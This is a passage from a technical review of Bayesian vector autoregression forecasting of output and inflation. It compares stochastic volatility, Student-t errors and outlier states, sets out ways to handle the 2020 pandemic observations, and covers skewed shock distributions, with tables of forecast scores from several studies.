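| Canadian industrial production | −2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
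| UK industrial production | −4 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| German industrial production | 9 | 4 | 4 | −1 |
| US inflation | 11 | −15 | 26 | 46 |
| Canadian inflation | 9 | 45 | 0 | −12 |
| UK inflation | 1 | −2 | 3 | 7 |
| German inflation | −53 | n/a | −33 | −112 |

The gains for US output were large, but abroad, t errors changed the score for industrial production by at most nine points. They improved the score for inflation in some cases and worsened it in others. The German entry is missing because a recorded 2.07 percent fall in prices in January 1991 produced another infinite score.

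The marginal likelihoods are no more consistent. Adding t errors to SV raised the figure by 123 for Canada but lowered it by 22 for Germany and 143 for the UK. The UK figures are hard to believe, because the constant-variance model also scored 761 points lower with t errors than with normal errors. A t distribution with many degrees of freedom is nearly normal, so the extra flexibility should not lower the marginal likelihood by nearly that much.

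Adding fat tails without SV made the UK point forecasts much worse. Three months ahead, the errors for inflation were almost twice those of the benchmark, a constant-variance model with normal errors. With both fat tails and SV, they were 5 percent smaller than the benchmark's. Chiu and colleagues attribute the poor forecasts without SV to outliers such as the interest rate jump of 1973, which made the fat-tailed model with constant variance overestimate how fat the tails were.

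Evidence from other economies is less specific to fat tails. Chan lists Cross and Poon's 2016 study, which used Australian data, among the papers showing that changing volatility matters for fit and forecasting in small BVARs. That supports SV but does not show what t errors add to it. For the euro area, Carriero and colleagues cite two studies prompted by the pandemic. Bobeica and Hartwig (2022), who focused on inflation, found that the pandemic data can shift parameter estimates and that fat tails bring some benefit in a BVAR. Alvarez and Odendahl (2021) also found distorted estimates and considered several ways of modelling outliers in volatility. Both studies give reasons to protect a euro-area model from extreme observations, which SV already does to some extent.

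### One month ahead, 1975 to 2021

Carriero and colleagues ran a much larger test of outlier states, using their 16 monthly US series and forecasts from January 1975 to February 2021. The table gives log Bayes factors relative to SV, based on joint log scores one month ahead. The row for 2015 to February 2020 is the total minus the values they reported for the other periods.

| Forecasts made in | Months | SVO | SVO-t | SV-t |
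|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–1984 | 120 | 33.22 | 8.25 | 10.37 |
| 1985–2007 | 276 | −9.69 | −41.94 | −52.00 |
| 2008–2014 | 84 | 29.50 | 21.53 | 13.69 |
| January 2015–February 2020 | 62 | 49.22 | 30.94 | 29.85 |
| March 2020–February 2021 | 12 | 232.59 | 225.33 | 193.28 |
| Whole period | 554 | 334.84 | 244.11 | 195.19 |

All three models beat SV over the whole period, and SVO does best. But 69 percent of SVO's lead over SV, and 92 percent of SVO-t's, comes from the pandemic year. The gains for 2015 to February 2020 look surprisingly large for a calm period, but most of them may come from the forecast made in February 2020 for March, when the first lockdowns began.

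Over the 40 years ending in 2014, SVO leads SV by 53 points, while SVO-t trails SV by 12 points and SV-t trails it by 28. Before the pandemic, a forecaster judging by this score would therefore have had a modest reason to add rare, large outliers and no reason to add t errors. These differences are all small compared with the 872 points gained over the same period by replacing a constant variance with SV.

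The extra terms slightly reduced accuracy from 1985 to 2007, when nothing extreme happened. SVO scored 0.04 a month lower than SV, and SVO-t scored 0.15 lower, in total across 16 series. SVO-t then gained 222 points over SV on forecasts made from March to June 2020, enough to offset about 120 years of losses at the Great Moderation rate of 0.15 a month. Simulation bias in SV's scores may exaggerate that gain, though.

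Outside crises, the extra terms made little difference. From July 2020 to February 2021, SVO-t scored 3 points better than SV, and SVO scored 1 point worse.

None of these joint scores measures accuracy for output or prices alone, but the parameter estimates suggest that fat tails matter more for output than for prices. In SV-t, the median estimate of the degrees of freedom is 3 for real income, consumption and industrial production, but 14 for consumer prices. The consumer price estimate is very uncertain, with a 68 percent interval from 3 to 32.

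### Up to two years ahead

Carriero and colleagues compared the CRPS of SVO-t and SV forecasts made from 1975 to 2017 for individual series at longer horizons. If the ratio of SVO-t's CRPS to SV's is below 1, SVO-t was more accurate.

| CRPS of SVO-t relative to SV | Real income | Real consumption | Industrial production | Producer prices | Consumer prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
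| 3 months | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| 12 months | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 24 months | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

One month ahead, all 16 ratios lie between 0.99 and 1.01. The gains appear slowly as the horizon lengthens and are substantial only at two years. They are largest for real income, the series with the most outliers. For consumer prices, SVO-t is slightly worse than SV at one and three months, equal at one year, and 3 percent better at two years.

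Point forecasts were usually within 1 or 2 percent of each other, so most of the gain comes from the width of the densities. Real income is a partial exception, with a two-year point forecast error 6 percent smaller under SVO-t. For consumer prices, the point forecast error was 3 percent larger, but the density forecast still improved.

An earlier draft of the study also compared the other models, so the models can be ranked at 24 months. The values in the SVO and SV-t columns of the next table are products of two published ratios and therefore contain some rounding error.

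| CRPS at 24 months relative to SV | Constant variance | SVO | SV-t | SVO-t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real income | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Real consumption | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Industrial production | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Producer prices | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Consumer prices | 0.97 | 1.02 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The t errors produce nearly all of the long-horizon gain. SV-t does as well as SVO-t or slightly better, while SVO hardly improves on SV except for real income. Although Carriero and colleagues prefer SVO-t, a forecaster interested only in long horizons could leave out the outlier states.

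The constant-variance model in the first column, which has no SV or outlier terms, beats all the other models at 24 months for income, consumption, industrial production and producer prices. For consumption and industrial production, SVO-t recovers only about half of the accuracy that SV loses relative to constant variance. At one month, SV beats constant variance by 2 to 7 percent for all five series in the table. At 12 months, constant variance is already ahead for income, consumption and industrial production, but 5 percent behind for consumer prices.

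### Why fit favours SVO and long horizons favour SVO-t

The difference in horizon probably explains the split in rankings better than the log score's sensitivity to the tails, although Carriero and colleagues cite both. At one month, the CRPS of SVO is within 1 percent of that of SVO-t for every series, so changing only the score produces a tie. SVO-t is clearly more accurate only when the horizon is also longer.

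The log score's sensitivity doesn't fully explain SVO's better fit either. SVO leads SVO-t by 91 points over the whole period, but only 7 come from the pandemic year, when probability in the far tails added most to the score. The largest part, 32 points, comes from 1985 to 2007. A likely reason is that SVO barely changes the middle of a shock's distribution, so it loses less than SVO-t in quiet months, which make up most of the sample.

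At 24 months, next month's tails matter much less than the level that volatility might have reached by then.

### Does slower variance growth explain the long-horizon gain?

Moderate outliers should raise the estimate of φ unless t errors absorb them, and under a random walk, a higher φ means wider densities at long horizons. This explanation for the long-horizon gain is an inference from how the models work. Carriero and colleagues did not test it directly, but several of their results fit it.

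If the densities widened in line with the actual errors, the CRPS and the point forecast error would grow by similar percentages as the forecast horizon lengthened.

| Growth from 1 to 24 months | Point error, SV | CRPS, SV | CRPS, SVO-t | CRPS, constant variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real consumption | 2% | 45% | 31% | 7% |
| Industrial production | 24% | 60% | 41% | 19% |
| Consumer prices | 62% | 89% | 82% | 80% |

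Consumption growth is barely harder to predict two years ahead than one month ahead, yet the CRPS under SV is 45 percent higher at the longer horizon. The SV densities must therefore be widening far more than the forecast errors. SVO-t has the same problem to a lesser degree, and the constant-variance model largely avoids it.

The ranking of the models is also consistent with this. The constant-variance model, which amounts to setting φ to zero, does best for most of these series. SVO, which still attributes moderate outliers to movements in λₜ, does little better than SV. Volatility estimates from other data support the same explanation. In the four-variable VAR of Chiu and colleagues, the estimated volatility of industrial production shocks swung widely in the 1970s and 1980s under plain SV, but declined smoothly when the errors had fat tails.

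Overestimating the starting level of volatility could not produce this pattern, because it would already make SV's densities too wide at one month, where SV's CRPS matches that of SVO-t.

The size of the effect is harder to explain. Suppose the forecaster knows the current variance of a shock and the variance stays at that level, but the model lets it follow a random walk. This raises the expected CRPS 24 months ahead by the following amounts.

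| φ | Increase in expected CRPS at 24 months |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | Less than 1% |
| 0.10 | 2% |
| 0.20 | 5% |
| 0.50 | 19% |

For industrial production, the CRPS under SV is about 30 percent higher than the CRPS under constant variance. Variance growth in a single series could explain this only if φ were above 0.5, which would make the standard deviation change by around 40 percent in a typical month. Spillovers between series probably add to the effect, because each simulated path contains 16 log-volatilities, and if any of them drifts very high, its shocks spread to other series through B and the lagged values.

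Carriero and colleagues also replaced the random walk with a persistent autoregression and found similar patterns, with SVO-t forecasting at least as well as SV. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, since an autoregression with ρ close to 1 slows variance growth very little over two years. Comparing the estimates of φ and the coverage of 24-month intervals across the models would test the explanation more directly.

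If the explanation is right, a forecaster could get much of the benefit of t errors by restraining the volatility process, with a smaller φ or a faster return to the mean. Adding t errors would then help less. The most recent comparison of normal and t errors uses mean-reverting volatility.

### Forecasts from 2021 to 2025

Shang and colleagues scored 19 VARs on ten quarterly US series, including GDP and the GDP deflator. The forecasts cover 2021Q1 to 2025Q3, and every estimation sample includes the pandemic quarters of 2020. Eight pairs of models differ only in whether the errors are normal or Student-t.

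| Model | Log score, normal, 1 quarter | Log score, t, 1 quarter | Gain from t, 1 quarter | Gain from t, 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant variance, triangular B | −15.08 | −14.11 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Constant variance, common t scale | −17.13 | −15.37 | 1.76 | 1.34 |
| Centred SV, triangular B | −13.21 | −13.41 | −0.20 | −0.52 |
| Centred SV, unrestricted B | −13.43 | −13.62 | −0.19 | −0.17 |
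| Centred common SV | −15.07 | −15.32 | −0.25 | 0.10 |
| Non-centred SV, triangular B | −13.08 | −13.26 | −0.18 | −0.12 |
| Non-centred SV, unrestricted B | −13.50 | −13.61 | −0.11 | 0.47 |
| Non-centred common SV | −15.11 | −15.22 | −0.11 | −0.25 |

Using t errors raised the score a great deal in both pairs of models with constant variance. In the six pairs with SV, t errors lowered the one-quarter score in all six and the four-quarter score in four. The best of the 19 models at both horizons has non-centred SV, a triangular B and normal errors.

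Shang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that t models outperform normal ones at both horizons. They compare averages over all models of each type, including those without SV, where normal errors do especially badly. Four of the ten normal models lack SV, compared with three of the nine t models. At the one-quarter horizon, the average density implied by the published scores is 8 percent higher for the t models than for the normal ones, but 16 percent lower among the 12 models with SV. The matched pairs are the better guide to whether a forecaster who already uses SV should add t errors.

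The rows with a common t scale or common SV include models from Chan's family, in which all series share one scale. In Chan's comparison, on 20 quarterly series up to 2013, adding t errors to common SV improved the fit. In Shang and colleagues' results, it lowered the one-quarter score by 0.25 in the centred version and 0.11 in the non-centred one. The two studies use different samples and treat the scales differently. Shang and colleagues rescale the t model's standardised shocks during estimation to keep the computation stable, so their results may not carry over exactly to the usual sampler.

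These comparisons rest on only 19 forecasts one quarter ahead and 16 four quarters ahead. A difference of 0.20 per quarter adds up to less than 4 log points over 19 quarters, and a single quarter could account for all of it. All six results are negative, but they are weaker evidence than six independent results would be, because the models are closely related and are scored on the same 19 outcomes. The scores are also joint across variables, so t errors might worsen the forecasts of tax revenue or commodity prices without affecting those of GDP and the deflator. Shang and colleagues did not test outlier states.

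Even so, the result agrees with the monthly evidence from 1985 to 2007, when adding t errors to SV also made one-step-ahead forecasts slightly less accurate. It also shows that the benefit can be large without SV, because past outliers would otherwise inflate the variance in every later quarter.

Restricting B to be triangular affected accuracy at least as much as the choice of shock distribution. In all five pairs of models that differ only in this restriction, the triangular model scored better than the order-invariant one, by 0.21 to 0.42 one quarter ahead and by 0.26 to 1.39 four quarters ahead. An unrestricted B for ten series has 45 more free parameters than a triangular one, and estimating them from about 250 quarters probably adds noise. However, the triangular models were scored with only one ordering of the ten series, and another ordering might have reduced or eliminated their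 advantage.

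## How should the observations of 2020 be treated when forecasting?

The data for spring 2020 should have very little influence on a VAR's coefficients, and several simple methods achieve this. The methods differ more in the forecast's starting values and in the assumed size of later shocks.

### Forecasts made after April 2020

US payrolls fell 15 percent in April 2020, or −180 percent at an annual rate (the monthly log change multiplied by 12, which can go below −100 percent). With data through April, the constant-variance BVAR of Carriero and colleagues had a median forecast for May of about −136 percent, a further fall of about 11 percent in one month. Its medians for the next few months were between −64 and −124 percent. The median for May was −17.8 percent with SV and −20.1 percent with SVO-t, or monthly falls of about 1.5 and 1.7 percent.

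A constant-variance model fits the 2020 observations partly by changing its coefficients. In *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, Lenza and Primiceri (2020) estimated the overall tightness of the Minnesota prior along with the rest of a monthly US model. When they included March to May 2020 as ordinary observations, the estimated prior became much looser on every coefficient, and the implied responses to an unemployment shock became explosive.

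SV avoided most of this distortion, but its forecasts carried forward the payroll error's April standard deviation of nearly 60. Under SVO-t, the persistent part of that standard deviation reached only about 12. In forecasts made in March, April and June 2020, the SV intervals were typically wider than even those of the constant-variance model.

### The starting-point problem

An outlier can still distort forecasts when the coefficients are protected from it, because the forecasts start from the latest data. In a first-order autoregression without an intercept, the forecast h months ahead is aʰyₜ. If the forecaster knows that a is exactly 0.5, there is no estimation error, but after growth of −180, the forecasts for the next three months are −90, −45 and −22.5. If growth was 2 the month before and the forecaster instead treats the outlier as missing, the best estimate of the missing value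 is 1, and the forecasts are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125.

An outlier in the starting point affects forecasts for longer when the model is in levels, because its coefficients are close to 1. If the coefficient a is 0.98 in a monthly model and output starts 10 percent below its normal level, the forecast for a year later is still almost 8 percent below normal.

*Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic* (Schorfheide and Song, 2021) uses a VAR that combines eight monthly and three quarterly US series, most of them in log levels. Schorfheide and Song published forecasts at the end of each month from April 2020 to August 2021, with coefficients estimated only on data up to January 2020. In May 2020, the model predicted that GDP would stay 15 to 20 percent below its December 2019 level until the end of 2021, and that unemployment would stay above 13 percent. By mid-2021,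 GDP had returned to its late-2019 level and unemployment was below 6 percent.

When Schorfheide and Song estimated the coefficients on all the data available in May, their median forecast put GDP at the end of 2020 more than 40 percent below its December 2019 level. When they excluded the pandemic from estimation, the forecast was about 20 percent below. This removed a large part of the error, but the forecast was still far too pessimistic. The remaining error came from applying the coefficients to the April figures. The model attributed the April collapse to very large shocks and projected lasting effects from them, because shocks in the earlier data had lasting effects. The median response in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Philadelphia Fed conducts each quarter, was much more accurate. Its respondents could use their judgment about how this recession differed from earlier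 ones.

### Dropping the worst months

From July 2020, the same model's forecasts were about as accurate as the survey's. In the second half of 2020, its forecasts of GDP and industrial production were accurate for about a year ahead and better than the survey's. But its July forecast for unemployment was too pessimistic, and the actual rate fell outside the 90 percent band. The model and the survey both missed the rise in inflation in 2021.

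Schorfheide and Song recommend leaving March to June 2020 out of the estimation and including everything afterwards. In January and July 2021, they compared this with estimating on all the data and with stopping in January 2020. The median forecasts were very similar under all three, because the model's six lags no longer reached back to June 2020 and the forecasts were therefore no longer conditioned on the March to June data. The intervals were widest with all the data and narrowest when the estimation stopped in January 2020. Leaving out the four months made them only slightly wider than the narrowest. Schorfheide and Song (2024) kept the recommendation in the version published in the *International Journal of Central Banking*.

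Dropping the abnormal months assumes that later shocks will be about as large as those in the rest of the sample. The forecaster must also decide which months were abnormal, and the answer depends on the series. A forecaster who dropped only March to June 2020 would treat the record swings in real income in early 2021 as ordinary data. Schorfheide and Song's model has no income series, so their test could not reveal this problem.

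Lenza and Primiceri accept dropping the pandemic months when estimating coefficients but not when forecasting, because doing so "vastly underestimates uncertainty". They based this on forecasts that used data through May 2020 and took the path of unemployment from a survey of private forecasters. When they dropped the pandemic months, the intervals for consumption over the next few months looked far too narrow to them, though outcomes were not yet available for comparison. They later softened the wording to "may underestimate uncertainty" in *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022).

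### A common scale that decays

Lenza and Primiceri's alternative keeps the constant covariance matrix Σ but multiplies all the errors by a scale sₜ:

yₜ = c + A₁yₜ₋₁ + … + Aₚyₜ₋ₚ + sₜuₜ,  uₜ ~ N(0, Σ)

The scale is 1 until February 2020, and March, April and May each have their own value, s₀, s₁ and s₂. From June it decays towards 1. In the month that comes j months after March,

sₜ = 1 + (s₂ − 1)ρʲ⁻²

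Here ρ is the share of the excess that remains from one month to the next. The error covariance matrix is sₜ²Σ, as in common SV, but the forecaster specifies when the jump occurs instead of inferring the timing from the data. Lenza and Primiceri argue that ordinary SV models use past data to estimate how much volatility can change in a month, and that nothing in the past resembled March and April 2020.

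The estimates of the three scales were about 17, 70 and 20. A scale of 1 means treating a month as ordinary, and an infinite scale means dropping it. April's scale of 70 gives it a weight of 1/4,900 in estimating the coefficients, which is almost the same as dropping it.

The difference from dropping the data appears in later months. The table shows how much larger than normal each shock's standard deviation would be if s₂ were 20.

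| ρ | June 2020 | December 2020 | May 2021 | May 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 16.2 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 18.1 | 10.1 | 6.4 | 2.5 |

Data ending in May 2020 contain no information about ρ, so the first forecasts depended entirely on its prior, which peaked at 0.8. The claim that dropping the data vastly understated uncertainty also depended on that prior.

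Schorfheide and Song tried the decaying scale in their own model in 2021. The median forecasts were close to those from the other methods, but the intervals were much wider, and Schorfheide and Song judged the GDP intervals unreasonably wide. They attributed this to an estimate of ρ that was too high. Their prior may have contributed. It has a mean of 0.8, whereas Lenza and Primiceri's has a mode of 0.8. Both have a standard deviation of 0.2, but the prior probability that ρ is above 0.95 is about 29 percent under Schorfheide and Song's prior and about 5 percent under Lenza and Primiceri's. By January 2021, however, the estimate also reflected at least seven months of data after May.

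They also based their judgment on plots for two forecast dates. A correct 90 percent interval can look too wide if the next few outcomes happen to fall near its centre, and successive quarters of one recovery provide little independent evidence.

For a forecaster of output and prices, the shared scale is a more basic weakness. It multiplies the standard deviations of inflation and employment shocks by the same factor, although the pandemic disturbed prices much less than employment. Lenza and Primiceri present the shared scale as an approximation for a period in which all variables had record movements. The scale's assumed decay also rules out a new jump, and they note that a second wave of infections might require extending the model.

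### Dummies and pandemic priors

A dummy variable for a single month adds a separate intercept to each equation in that month. With a flat prior, the dummy can absorb the whole error, so the month has no effect on the estimates of the other coefficients. In an earlier draft by Carriero and colleagues, an SV model with a dummy for every month from March 2020 gave nearly the same point forecasts as SVO-t. But because the dummies absorbed all the errors, the estimated volatility and the width of the forecast intervals stayed at their February 2020 levels. Carriero and colleagues considered these intervals unrealistically narrow.

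In *Pandemic Priors*, Cascaldi-Garcia (2022) added such dummies for March to August 2020 to a constant-variance BVAR with a Minnesota prior and eight monthly US series. In forecasts made in March 2022, the dummies barely affected consumer prices but had a large effect on the labour market. The model predicted that unemployment would start rising almost immediately without the dummies, but would fall for about eight more months with them. These differences came from the coefficients, because the model has 12 lags and the outliers were no longer among the lagged values used to start the forecasts. Cascaldi-Garcia did not compare these forecasts with outcomes.

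A revision, Cascaldi-Garcia (2023), lets the forecaster choose how much to learn from the abnormal months. In the notation used here, the vector of dummy coefficients for each month has the prior

dₜ ~ N(0, Σ/ψ²)

When ψ is close to zero, the prior is flat and the dummies absorb nearly everything. When ψ is very large, the dummies are close to zero and the month counts as ordinary. Because dₜ is independent of the error uₜ, their sum has covariance matrix

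(1 + 1/ψ²)Σ

For estimating the coefficients, the dummies are therefore equivalent to multiplying the errors by √(1 + 1/ψ²) in every abnormal month. This is Lenza and Primiceri's model with one scale for all those months. The dummies still assume a scale common to all series, because the prior standard deviation of each series' shift is the same multiple of that series' error standard deviation. Cascaldi-Garcia presents them as avoiding this assumption, since each series can shift by a different amount. Unsurprisingly, the two methods gave similar estimates of how the economy responds to shocks.

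Cascaldi-Garcia chooses ψ by maximising the marginal likelihood. In a simulation with shocks of 5 to 20 standard deviations, the best value was 0.075, corresponding to a scale of 13.4. The best value for the US data also discounted most, but not all, of the information from the pandemic months.

The dummies leave the forecast's starting point unchanged. Each dummy accounts for a month's values only when they are on the left-hand side of the equation. With 12 lags, the April 2020 figures are therefore still among the regressors, with full weight, from September 2020 to April 2021. In this model, the error variance returns to normal right after the last month with a dummy, while Lenza and Primiceri's scale is still decaying.

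### Pandemic indicators

Ng proposed in 2021 that economists use indicators of the pandemic to remove its effects from the data before estimating a model. According to Carriero and colleagues, Ng found that once the data were adjusted, the economy's responses to other shocks looked similar before and after the pandemic began. This supports keeping the pre-pandemic coefficients, but it is not a test of density forecasts.

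Starting the forecast from cleaned data can also solve the starting-point problem. But to predict actual employment, a forecaster must then add the effect of the pandemic back in, which requires forecasting the pandemic itself. The density is too narrow if it leaves out the uncertainty in the pandemic forecast.

### Treating outliers as missing

Carriero and colleagues also tested an SV model that treats extreme values as missing. It flags any value more than five times the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the data) from the series' median, which is about 6.7 standard deviations for a normal distribution. For payrolls, the rule flagged March through June 2020.

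In each MCMC cycle, the sampler uses the model and the rest of the data to draw replacements for the flagged values. Forecasts start from these replacements, which directly addresses the starting-point problem. This method takes several times as long to estimate as ordinary SV. Estimated payroll volatility rose only to about 8 in April 2020.

With data through April, this model predicted that payroll growth would turn positive in the fourth quarter of 2020 and then stay near 4 percent a year. SVO-t, which started from the actual figures, predicted a slump until mid-2021 followed by faster growth.

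Replacing the values assumes that they contain no information about the following months. That is reasonable for a strike or a one-off payment but riskier for a collapse in employment, which might lead to more job losses or to rapid rehiring. The method also depends on the threshold. The unemployment rate never crossed it in 2020, so the model could only fit that jump as a change in persistent volatility. This probably explains why its intervals for unemployment were wider than those of SVO-t in September and December 2020, although its intervals for most other series were narrower.

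### Which method forecast best in 2020 and 2021?

In their draft, Carriero and colleagues scored forecasts made from March 2020 to February 2021. The missing-data model had the best CRPS overall and beat SV for all 16 series at three and six months. Its point forecasts one month ahead were also better for many series, with errors about 40 percent smaller for consumer price inflation. SVO-t and the model with dummies performed about equally well, and both beat SV for most series at three and six months.

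The published version used log scores instead, and the result reversed: the missing-data model was about 950 points behind SV. For example, if one normal forecast has a standard deviation of 8 and misses the outcome by 60, while another has a standard deviation of 30 and misses by 90, the first has the better CRPS (55 compared with 73), but its log score is worse by 22. Similarly, the missing-data model's forecasts were centred closer to the outcomes, but their densities were very narrow and put almost no probability on another outlier.

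Both results rest on only 12 months. For some series, such as hourly earnings, most of the missing-data model's advantage came from avoiding a few very large errors early in the pandemic. The model's density forecasts made from 1985 to 2017 were about as accurate as those of SVO-t up to a year ahead. At two years, they were sometimes slightly better or slightly worse.

### Known dates or random outliers?

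The table compares the treatments by what they do to a forecast made soon after the outliers.

| Treatment | Starting point | Shocks assumed in later months |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping months from estimation | Actual data | As in the remaining sample |
| Decaying common scale | Actual data | Larger for all series, then gradually normal |
| Monthly dummies | Actual data | As estimated without the dummied months |
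| Pandemic indicators | Cleaned data, if used for forecasting | Depend on the forecast of the pandemic |
| Missing data | Estimated replacements | Persistent volatility, no new outliers |
| SVO-t | Actual data | Persistent volatility, with occasional new outliers |

Treating the dates of the abnormal period as known is simple and can make the forecast more stable, but most methods that do this don't allow for another outlier. Random outlier states do allow for one, and the forecaster doesn't have to decide when the abnormal period began or ended. Allowing for more outliers makes the intervals wider. In June 2020, the 68 percent interval for payroll growth in late 2021 ran from −16 to 19 percent when outliers were treated as missing data, and from about −25 to 33 percent with SVO-t. Methods with known dates can also produce wide intervals if the forecaster assumes that large shocks will continue,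 as with the decaying scale.

Papers published in 2026 still treat the 2020 observations differently. Shang and Woźniak's benchmark gives them their own variance regime, while Shang and colleagues simply keep them in the estimation sample.

The observations of 2020 no longer affect the starting point of forecasts made now, so the main question is whether they are evidence of how often outliers will occur. In SVO, the estimated outlier probability for payrolls was 1.1 percent a month, which implies about seven outliers in the sample. If four of them were March to June 2020, treating those months as missing would lower the probability to about 0.65 percent, or from one outlier every 7.6 years to one every 13. Removing all four months discards evidence that such shocks happen, but keeping them counts one pandemic as four independent events, because SVO draws each month's outlier state separately.

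## Do the shocks also need to be skewed or free of a fixed form?

Models with SV and normal shocks have forecast the lower tail of US output growth about as well as a method designed for tail risk. Skewed shocks and more flexible distributions have improved some density forecasts of inflation and unemployment. For US output, they have improved forecasts slightly in some comparisons and worsened them in others.

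### A lower tail that moves more than the upper one

Student-t errors and outlier states are symmetric, so a shock of −5 is as likely as one of +5. Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone challenged this assumption in 2019 with quantile regression, which fits a separate equation to each chosen point of the distribution. The equation for the 5 percent quantile, for example, predicts the growth rate that the economy has a 5 percent chance of falling below. Their predictors were the latest growth figure and the Chicago Fed's index of financial conditions. They found that the lower quantiles of US growth varied much more over time than the upper ones, and described the distribution as skewed to the left in recessions, with a longer lower tail, and closer to symmetric in expansions.

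Carriero, Clark and Marcellino (2022), in *Capturing Macroeconomic Tail Risks with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions*, reply that symmetric densities can produce the same pattern. If the forecast is normal with mean m and standard deviation s, its 5 and 95 percent quantiles are m − 1.645s and m + 1.645s. A lower mean moves both quantiles down, and a higher standard deviation moves them apart. In their example, when the mean falls from 0 to −2 and the standard deviation rises from 1 to 2, the lower quantile drops from −1.65 to −5.29, while the upper one drops only from 1.65 to 1.29.

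Their BVAR contains GDP growth, unemployment, inflation, the funds rate and the financial conditions index, with Cholesky SV. Its volatility innovations are independent of the shocks to growth, so the equations don't make volatility rise when growth falls. The link comes from the data, in which large errors have tended to occur in recessions. Estimated volatility therefore rises at about the same time as weak growth and tight credit lower the mean through the lag coefficients. The correlation between the estimated volatility of GDP growth and its four-quarter average is −0.26.

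This mechanism also has a limit, because a very large shock of either sign moves both tails further from the centre. When the data for the second quarter of 2020 arrived, the model's 5 percent quantile for the next quarter's growth fell from −3.9 to −23.5, and its 95 percent quantile rose from about 6 to 19.3.

### How well do symmetric shocks forecast the tails?

To compare how much the two tails move, Carriero and colleagues computed average growth in the worst 5 percent and the best 5 percent of each density. In estimates that use the full sample to 2019, the lower average four quarters ahead varied 1.6 times as much as the upper one under SV and 1.7 times as much under quantile regression. In real-time forecasts from 1985 to 2019, the ratio was 0.8 under SV and 1.4 under quantile regression, and one quarter ahead it was below 1 for both. The asymmetry is therefore much weaker in real-time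 forecasts, partly because they exclude the recessions of the 1970s and early 1980s.

They then scored the quantile forecasts directly. For the 5 percent quantile, the penalty is 0.95 when the outcome is one point below the forecast and 0.05 when it is one point above. The table gives the BVAR's average score for GDP growth divided by that of quantile regression, so a value below 1 means the BVAR did better.

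| SV relative to quantile regression | 1 quarter, to 2019 | 4 quarters, to 2019 | 1 quarter, to 2021 | 4 quarters, to 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% quantile | 1.14 | 1.02 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| CRPS weighted towards the lower tail | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 95% quantile | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

None of the differences in the first two rows is statistically significant. In the 140 quarters to 2019, about seven outcomes should fall below a correct 5 percent quantile, and there were only three US recessions. A single episode could therefore account for the 14 percent disadvantage one quarter ahead. Equal accuracy is a reasonable reading of these results, but there could also be a real difference that the tests didn't detect.

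Quantile regression became erratic in the pandemic. It estimates each quantile with a separate equation, and nothing keeps the quantiles in order. For the fourth quarter of 2020, it put the 5 percent quantile at 13.5, above the 95 percent quantile at −2.1, which is impossible. These erratic forecasts account for some of the BVAR's large advantage in the upper tail.

Carriero and colleagues tried a BVAR that allows skewed forecast densities. A common volatility factor enters the equations for the series, so one shock can lower expected growth and raise its variance in the same quarter. The density has a longer lower tail because it averages over calm outcomes with a higher centre and volatile ones with a lower centre. A symmetry test on the simulated forecasts rejected symmetry for GDP growth at only 7 percent of dates one quarter ahead, close to the 5 percent expected by chance, and at 19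 percent of dates four quarters ahead. For inflation, the figures were 37 and 53 percent. The model's forecasts of the lower tail of growth were no better overall than those from ordinary SV, but it forecast the tails best in simulated data with a strong negative link between growth and volatility shocks.

### Adding skewness to the shocks

A series can be skewed even if its shocks are not. Karlsson, Mazur and Nguyen (2022), in *Vector autoregression models with skewness and heavy tails*, measured skewness in monthly US data from 1970 to 2019. Their measure is zero for a symmetric distribution and negative for one with a longer lower tail. It was −1.14 for growth in industrial production but only −0.13 for the residuals of a constant-variance VAR, so the lagged terms accounted for nearly all the asymmetry.

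Their model adds one term to a Student-t shock:

vₜ = γ(qₜ² − d/(d − 2)) + √λₜ · qₜ · εₜ

Here qₜ is the same random scale as in SV-t, and γ sets the direction and strength of the skewness. Subtracting d/(d − 2), the average of qₜ², keeps the shock's overall mean at zero. If γ is negative, the shock has a lower mean and a wider spread in months when the scale is large. With d = 10, γ = −0.5 and λₜ = 1, the shock has a mean of −0.9 and a standard deviation of 1.7 in a month when qₜ² is 3. If qₜ² is 0.8, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.9. Across all values of qₜ, the shock's distribution has a skewness of −0.58.

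Higher volatility weakens this effect because λₜ multiplies only the symmetric term. If λₜ rises to 4, the skewness shrinks to −0.28. A constant γ therefore implies the least skewness in volatile recessions, the opposite of what Adrian and colleagues described.

Karlsson and colleagues fitted the model to industrial production, consumer prices, unemployment and the VIX, an index of expected share price volatility. Adding SV to the constant-variance model with normal shocks raised the log marginal likelihood by 171. The best symmetric t errors added another 20, and skewness added 9 more. Most of the gain from skewness probably came from the VIX, the only series with clear evidence of it. Inflation and unemployment showed little sign of skewness. For industrial production, the posterior probability that γ is positive was 85 percent, which suggests a longer upper tail rather than extra downside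 risk.

They also made forecasts for 2000 to 2019. Without SV, fat tails and skewness significantly improved density forecasts of industrial production up to a year ahead. For inflation, they improved the forecasts at one month but made them significantly worse at longer horizons. With SV, the models with both features forecast significantly better than those with normal shocks, but only at longer horizons. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of skewness from that of fat tails, but the point forecasts do. When each series had its own scale, adding skewness to SV with t errors reduced the mean squared error of year-ahead industrial production forecasts by about 1 percent and changed that of inflation forecasts by less than 1 percent.

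### Letting skewness change and affect the economy

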